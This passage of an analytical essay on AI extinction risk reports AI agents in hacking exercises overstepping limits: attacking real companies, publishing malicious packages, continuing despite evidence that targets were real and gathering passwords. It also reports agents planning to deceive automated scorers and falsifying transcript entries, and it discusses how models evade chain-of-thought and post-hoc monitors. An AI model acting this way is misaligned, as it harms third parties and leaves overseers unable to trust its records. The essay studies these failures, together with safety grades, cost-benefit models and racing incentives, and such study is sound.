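This fits MIRI's argument that training a model to finish long, difficult tasks also trains it to get around obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. It does not show that the agents had any lasting aim of their own. They were trying to get a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents planned to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But the agents also began to gather access and passwords because these might be useful to the group later, which is a small example of the behaviour MIRI expects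 from a system with almost any goal.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break through any isolation, unlike the agents at OpenAI. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking that it ships with its products.

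In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the exercise, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task.

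Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It has since changed its mind. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that its actions might cause harm but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

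Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it has studied closely. The classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those that supervise Claude's autonomous coding would have blocked two. New monitors that can interrupt a model mid-action reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that nothing was real misled the monitor too.

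In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a 30% failure rate is still too high to rely on as a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately.

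The incidents are weak evidence against the safeguards that customers get, because those safeguards were off. Hanania's complaint about crash tests without seat belts is fair in this respect. But the critics worry most about what happens inside the companies, where the record is poor. The layers of protection there weren't independent, because at both companies the decision to test a model at full strength removed several of them at once and left isolation as the main protection.

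Companies can fix some of the weaknesses in their safeguards. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. It has also strengthened its sandboxes, though a model in training still reached the internet on September 20.

### Why success might not carry over

Even if the companies fix these faults, the same safeguards might stop working as models improve, for several reasons.

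Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better or worse in the real world, so the 30% figure could be too high or too low. Mythos 5 already seemed sensitive to its audience. It was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

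Chain-of-thought monitoring has a similar weakness because it works only if models write down what they are doing. OpenAI's agents did this very openly, even while planning to fool the scorer, which helps explain why the monitors look so effective in hindsight. Anthropic points out that models don't always write down everything that affects their choices. Shah and Dragan criticized GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning had become less transparent. If that trend continues, OpenAI could lose one of its most useful safeguards just as its models become more dangerous.

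Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified some entries in at least 96. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

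Another problem is that people may not be able to understand what they are checking. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

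MIRI warns against depending on an AI whose aims people cannot check. That dependence was tolerable in August because people could still verify some of the work, and because a careful human with enough time would have done it better. Neither would be true with a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, as an open question.

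Speed also makes supervision harder. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents in July exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 300 every half hour on average. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would solve this problem but make the company more dependent on the monitor being right.

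Companies may also miss misaligned behaviour if they mostly test one agent at a time. Research published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code ran it after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

None of this proves that safeguards will fail on stronger systems, and some may get better. Isolating a model does not require understanding its aims, and developers can use capable models to find holes in a sandbox before other models do.

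The attack does count against the idea that there will be no warning at all. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". It does seem to have been a major warning shot, since the agents were clumsy and wrote down their plans, and the damage was repairable. Nobody can know yet whether it will be the last. Even a good warning is useful only if people act on it, and there had already been smaller warnings since May.

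### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. They graded against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their marks on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

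| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety, which concerns extinction and loss of control, was the weakest area. The institute's summary says that no company did better than C- there, but its table shows no grade above D+. The reviewers gave credit for some attempts, such as Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that reading a model's reasoning or studying its inner workings would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

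These grades measure what companies do and disclose, not whether a safeguard would stop a model. A company could raise its grade considerably by publishing more. The institute also campaigns about the dangers of AI, and some of its reviewers, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have warned about extinction for years. A panel that thought the danger overstated would probably have given higher marks for existential safety. The ranking is more trustworthy than the level of the grades, since a severe panel would lower every company's grade.

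Changes in the grades over time weakly support the critics' premise that safeguards improve more slowly than models. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later their scores had risen by 0.02, 0.18 and 0.25 points, while their models had become far more capable. The support is weak because the institute changed its indicators between the two editions, and reviewers may expect more as models become more dangerous. The 2026 grades also use only evidence from before June 3, so they do not reflect the break-ins or the changes that followed.

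In 2025, SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage risk, rated all 12 companies it examined as weak or very weak, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

### Whether companies estimate the remaining risk

The critics say residual risk is too high, so one would expect a company's safety framework to estimate it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer checked whether the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did. MIRI published the review, but the views in it are the three writers' own. They looked for estimates of the chance that a company would overlook a dangerous ability, fail to detect it in tests, or be unable to provide adequate safeguards, and of the risk that would remain. None of the five frameworks specified how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would quantify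 that risk.

Collman and colleagues also complain that the frameworks confuse test results with facts. Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", for example, where they think it should have written about models that it *assesses* to pose such risks. This may sound pedantic, but a clean test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that the tests miss such an ability 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has it anyway is

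0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

A company using the kind of framework they want would report the 7% and then estimate how much its safeguards reduced it. Several existing frameworks in effect treated a clean result as if the chance were zero.

The review of the frameworks praises Anthropic for looking out for early signs of dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind for discussing models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. But it notes that Anthropic had standards for deployment and security and none for training, although training itself can be dangerous. It also criticises Google DeepMind for treating automated AI research as a form of misuse by outsiders, when the main danger is that the company itself builds something it can't control.

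Collman and colleagues respond to the objection that any figure for the chance of extinction would be a guess. They say that companies are already guessing when they decide to go ahead, and that other people can criticise and improve a guess that is written down. I think this is right for the parts that someone can check, such as how often a test misses an ability that researchers have deliberately given a model. A single figure for the chance of extinction would be much harder to check, and a low one could reassure people more than it should.

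The review is old, and in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version it covers. By June 2026 all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. So the leading companies had evidently not met the main objection by then.

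AI companies have met some of the smaller demands for safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework now covers misalignment and the company's own use of its models, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits.

### Automated safety research

There is also serious evidence against the critics' premise. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an attempt to have AI do some of the safety work. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again.

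Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They averaged this share over three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average, and a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark would score zero. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and an AI monitor checked the agents' code for cheating.

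The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary. In a further week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten failures at once in two larger models, one with 72 billion weights.

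The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to suggest a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues say that it is not a direct comparison. The difference in cost may matter more. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. If safety work of this kind becomes so cheap, it could speed up along with model development.

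But the study covers only failures that people have already identified and learned to measure. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so before July its agents would have had no benchmark for the failure that occurred. Having several good benchmarks also mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

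The failure that MIRI fears most may be impossible to measure in this way, because a system waiting for its chance to act would pass the benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because an automated researcher can be dangerous on problems where people must judge its work and may misjudge it. Their result therefore makes it more likely that companies can control known faults in the models leading up to superintelligence, but it gives little reason to expect the same method to align the superintelligence itself.

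### Low ratings and safety cases

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment as low. This agrees with what Hubinger and Coxon say about present models, so the critics have no need to dispute it. But "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, so the rating isn't the estimate of residual risk that Collman and colleagues want. Anthropic was also rating its own model, a few months after its checks had missed the problem with Mythos 5. It has since added tests for that kind of behaviour, which makes the rating more believable, but it says that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release is still hard. A low rating for Opus 5.5 also doesn't show that the risk from its successors will be low.

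OpenAI has made a more ambitious proposal to require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot proceed without showing that the work is safe enough. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already required safety cases before the public release of certain models. Requiring them before training would fill the gap that Collman and colleagues found in Anthropic's framework. It would also have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during the training of the model responsible.

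The proposal does not show that anybody can write a sound safety case for a superintelligence. Before a training run, the evidence must come from earlier, weaker models, so the case depends on the assumption that their behaviour carries over to the new one. Developers could reduce this problem by pausing several times during the run to test the model and update the argument, as long as the model doesn't behave differently when tested. Somebody would also need the authority to reject a weak case and the willingness to do so while rivals continue. In July, the index's reviewers recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers.

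## How much extinction risk would be acceptable

To reject a safety case for leaving too much risk, or to call a safeguard inadequate, one needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable. The leading companies' frameworks set no limit on residual risk, so the standard has to come from elsewhere, and the possible standards differ much more than most estimates of the risk do.

### What AI researchers estimate

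The most quoted estimates come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. They estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey. About a quarter gave at least 25%.

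The survey's wording covers more than death, so someone who expected everyone to survive under permanent machine control could still give a high answer. This makes it unclear how much of the 10% refers to extinction. Other studies define catastrophe much more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a $100 billion financial loss was enough to count as catastrophic.

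AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about one in ten. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, the share of researchers answering 10% or more would fall from a half to about one in twenty. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, gives good reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think the bias is far smaller than that. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and researchers who had given little thought to the effects of very advanced AI had the same median that year as everyone else.

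Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round of the survey, objecting to questions written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Asking about extinction does make people think about it. When another team simply asked researchers what concerned them, only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation first because it is already happening.

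Estimates of existential risk from AI vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event before it began. Even among AI researchers, answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Their agreement with the latest human median is not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing.

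None of these answers shows what risk the researchers would accept. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster, and another 34% preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, though the surveys asked different questions.

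### Asking companies to calculate it

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told the Guardian in May 2025 that companies building superintelligence should themselves calculate the probability of losing control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton. Compton recalled approving the first nuclear test after the odds of a runaway reaction were calculated to be slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark hopes that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for common safety rules. His own estimate of the probability is above 90%, based on work with his students on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

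The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a less comforting account of the atomic bomb precedent. Three physicists on the bomb project studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. A company estimating its chance of losing control of a superintelligence would have to rely much more on judgement than the physicists, who could calculate from the laws of physics.

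*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests also measuring narrower quantities that researchers can test, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or that essential services recover after a specified disruption. Estimating extinction risk from these measurements would still depend on assumptions about systems that nobody has built.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

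Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can predict car crashes from millions of similar past ones, but extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. There is also no accepted theory for calculating its probability, whereas astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's known orbit. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of judging extinction risk.

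The disagreement among forecasters suggests that the risk of extinction from AI is hard to estimate. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" about the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, though he thought 10% was not unreasonable.

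Grace replies that governments are already guessing, much as Collman and colleagues say companies are. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is betting on how large the harms and benefits will be. She doesn't claim that the survey's figures are reliable, and says the right response to them is often more careful study.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base policy on the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk of extinction. But a rough estimate can be good enough if it is far above or below the level of risk we would accept.

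### Limits in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as the most a member of the public should have to tolerate for society's benefit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and less than one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. Federal Aviation Administration guidance allows an airliner to have a given catastrophic failure no more than about once per billion flight hours.

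A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or about 1% a year, is 10,000 times the broadly acceptable risk in British guidance and 100 times the maximum tolerable risk. Under the same guidance's separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, an accident that kills 50 people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A 1% yearly chance of killing eight billion people is 50 times that limit.

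The conversion works for Hubinger's figure because he gave a ten-year period. The survey question had no deadline, but if researchers had in mind a 10% risk spread over 75 years, the yearly risk would still be about 0.14%, or 1,400 times one in a million. Someone who applies the industrial limits to AI therefore doesn't need a precise estimate. Hubinger's figure could be 1,000 times too high and the risk would still be ten times what the British regulator calls broadly acceptable.

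The comparison has weaknesses. Engineers estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves and can correct the estimate with experience, but nothing similar could correct an estimate of extinction risk. Five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American goal.

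These limits also reflect what society gets in return for the risk. A reactor competes with other ways of making electricity, so people give up little by insisting that it be very safe. The British regulator accepts more risk where the benefits are larger and further precautions would cost far too much. An advocate of AI can argue that curing most diseases is worth more than cheap electricity, but this argument requires some way of weighing lives against benefits.

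### What a life is worth

US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

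A person would be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. People could spread it over twenty years, paying $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

This is what removing the whole risk would be worth, and real spending might remove only a little of it. In Jones's model, society should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. The best share of income to spend, s, then satisfies

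s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Since $10 million is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year, V is 180. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. Society should therefore spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

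Jones then works out a fuller version, which assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% a year.

He also lets the assumptions vary widely. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a remaining life from 90 to 270 years of consumption. Spending a year's GDP removes between none and 99% of the removable risk, and the risk arrives after 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending still averages more than 8% of GDP a year. In some cases it is zero, mostly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. All these results count only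 people already alive.

For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease killed about 0.3% of people. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, but the comparison shows that lost output can be a cost of safety, so income people forgo because AI arrives later could count towards his totals.

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion, more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. No AI company could pay for even this much safety work by itself. Jones's estimates of how effective the spending would be are also little more than guesses. Someone at MIRI might say that no amount of money would make present methods work, in which case the only useful spending would be on delaying AI development.

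Jones's values also help quantify Grace's point about implicit bets. Suppose a $290 billion programme would halve the risk of extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Someone who agrees that the programme would work but rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below about one in 6,000.

Under this approach, a risk is acceptable when reducing it further would cost more than the reduction is worth, so there is no fixed limit. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be unacceptable if a company could remove it cheaply. Avoiding that chance is worth $10 to each American, or $3.4 billion in total.

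### The taxi at the bridge

Cost-benefit calculations don't determine who may take the risk on whose behalf. Häggström imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives toward a bridge that has begun to lift for a waiting ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree.

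Writing in August 2025, Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. He grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but objects that more than eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, that nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and that the driver, unlike Altman, had asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and the world survived. If the danger was real, this would not vindicate the decision, because a driver who jumps the bridge will also usually land safely.

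A personal limit is another possible standard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. He does not disclose his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks developers have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

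Häggström recognises that medical consent does not transfer easily to technology. A patient can refuse an operation, but if each of eight billion people could veto any project that affected everyone, almost no large project would go ahead. If they had no veto, some people would bear a risk they had not agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw no such elections in 2025.

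This is a strong argument about who should decide, since a company has no obvious right to choose a Faust parameter for everyone else. It doesn't settle what the limit should be, because informed voters might accept a 2% risk, or even 10%. It is also unclear whose elections would count, since American voters can't consent for people in India. And a vote to stop would deny the benefits to people who wanted them, some of whom might die without them.

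### What people alive now could gain

The taxi passengers stood to save only five minutes. If one of them were dying and the hospital were across the bridge, they might tell the driver to jump. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to start the debate about extinction from AI, makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, because ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive if nobody finds a cure.

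In a simple version, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which cured ageing would give them 1,400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. By this standard, Hubinger's 10% would be easily acceptable.

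But Bostrom doesn't conclude that companies should go as fast as possible, because waiting may lower the risk. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If the risk of extinction is 20%, those who die during a one-year delay each lose an 80% chance at a very long life. For people alive now, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points (0.75% of 80%). In many cases, Bostrom favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

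The right length of wait differs from person to person. An 85-year-old has roughly a 9% chance of dying within a year, so by the same calculation a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 8 points to be worth it to them. For a ten-year-old, almost any reduction would do. (Both might also care about what happens to the other.)

Jones reached a similar result in earlier work. He considered an AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if the AI also reduces mortality. One reason is that extra money matters less the richer people are, while an extra year of life keeps its value.

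A rough calculation illustrates this. The assumptions in his 2025 paper imply that a year of life is worth about 5.5 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's. A year is worth 4.5 now and could never be worth more than 5.5, however rich people became. Nobody should accept a risk of death above 1 − 4.5/5.5, or 18%, even for unlimited wealth. But doubling a person's remaining years at today's income would justify a risk of up to 50%.

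### Future generations and discounting

Häggström and Bostrom would both want to know how likely extinction is, but agreeing on the number wouldn't settle whether to accept it. Much depends on who counts. Let L₀ be the average years a living person has left without superintelligence and L₁ the years with it. Let F be the years of life that future generations would have, per person now alive, if humanity survives. Building superintelligence, instead of never building it, then adds to the total only if

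p < (L₁ − L₀)/(L₁ + F)

Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth, which Bostrom considered conservative. That is 1.25 million future people for each person alive today, so if each future person lives 80 years, F is 100 million. The table keeps Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years and changes only what counts. With 1% discounting, each year of life counts 1% less than the year before.

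| What counts | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Living people, no discounting | 97% |
| Living people, discounting at 1% a year | 67% |
| Living people, discounting at 3% a year | 30% |
| Living and future people, no discounting | 0.0014%, about 1 in 74,000 |

Counting future people matters by far the most. Discounting lowers the acceptable risk for living people, because most of the promised years are far away. But it also gives future generations less weight. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts only about 1/23,000 as much as one today. Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. Häggström considers longtermism, the view that gives great weight to future people, an impractical detour in this debate. If AI may kill everyone now alive by 2030, he sees no need to argue about people who might live a million years later.

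The last row also assumes that humanity would survive without AI. Aaronson accepts 2% partly because he thinks AI might save people from other threats. When F is very large, the rule is roughly that AI should remove more extinction risk than it adds. If other dangers carried a 5% chance of extinction and a superintelligence would eliminate them all, a 2% risk from building it would be worth taking for future people too.

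Governments and companies are mostly deciding when to build advanced AI rather than whether to. A ten-year delay would do future generations almost no harm, so anyone who gives them much weight should wait for even a small reduction in risk. Someone who counts only people alive today should also wait if each year of delay cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, both should favour slowing down now. They would disagree later, once safety research had slowed so much that each further year of delay would lead to more deaths among people alive today than it was expected to prevent.

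## Whether rival companies can slow down together

Someone who thinks a slowdown is worthwhile still has to get every serious competitor to join it. Companies might do so voluntarily if each finds slowing down profitable as long as the others slow down too. Otherwise a government would have to force them to.

### When two firms would hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never start again. In the new model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), so it can pause and later resume. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

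The risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety. There is no risk while safety keeps up. Once the leading firm's model gets ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and a wider gap may make one more likely. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

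Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's development lowers them. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with safety, a policy the two economists call pacing, profits grow at only g × (α − β), but nobody runs any risk. In the simplest case, the disaster rate is a constant h whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

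(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

The lower cutoff is the extra growth both firms get by racing together. If h is below it, racing is worth more to them than safety, and they cannot sustain pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing when its rival will race anyway. If h is above it, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, the firms may end up either racing or pacing.

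The table shows the cutoffs for an α of 20% a year and a β of 10%, which are invented figures.

| Speed of safety, compared with racing | Only racing if the yearly disaster rate is below | Racing or pacing | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% | 7.5–15% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 5–10% | 10% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 2.5–5% | 5% |

Firms have more reason to keep development in step with safety progress when the hazard is larger, because they have more to lose. Faster safety progress also strengthens the case, because firms give up less growth by keeping in step with it.

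AI companies' revenue has been growing much faster than 20% a year, which makes restraint harder. If α were 100% and β 50%, and safety moved at half the speed of racing, firms would always race when the disaster rate was below 25% a year. Hubinger's estimate of the risk comes to about 1% a year, so two companies that shared it and cared only about profit would race. Real executives presumably also care about staying alive, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms take into account any of the harm to other people.

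In the middle range, the firms are again in a stag hunt, where both would be better off pacing but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep the leader racing.

Firms can also lose the chance to slow down together. Two tied firms whose technology is slightly ahead of safety will pause until safety catches up. If their technology is far ahead, they keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster. A joint slowdown may therefore be easier to arrange now than after a few more years of racing, although nobody knows how to measure how far ahead of safety real companies are.

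### Why hidden models spoil it

The firms described so far can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them. A firm could use that time to build a lead before its rival responded. In the middle range, firms can then sustain pacing only if the hidden period is short enough.

With the figures in the table's middle row and a discount rate of 15% a year, the limit on the hidden period is about 4.7 years at a disaster rate of 7% and about one year at 5.5%. If profits, discounting and danger all moved five times as fast, which may be closer to the AI industry's pace, the one-year limit would fall to about eleven weeks. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for longer than that, but it had announced the model, so its rivals at least knew that it existed.

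Secrecy is a greater problem than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats a hidden model as harmless until its owner releases it, while the critics mostly fear internal use. Letting outsiders see hidden models would reassure rivals and could also reveal dangers that arise before release.

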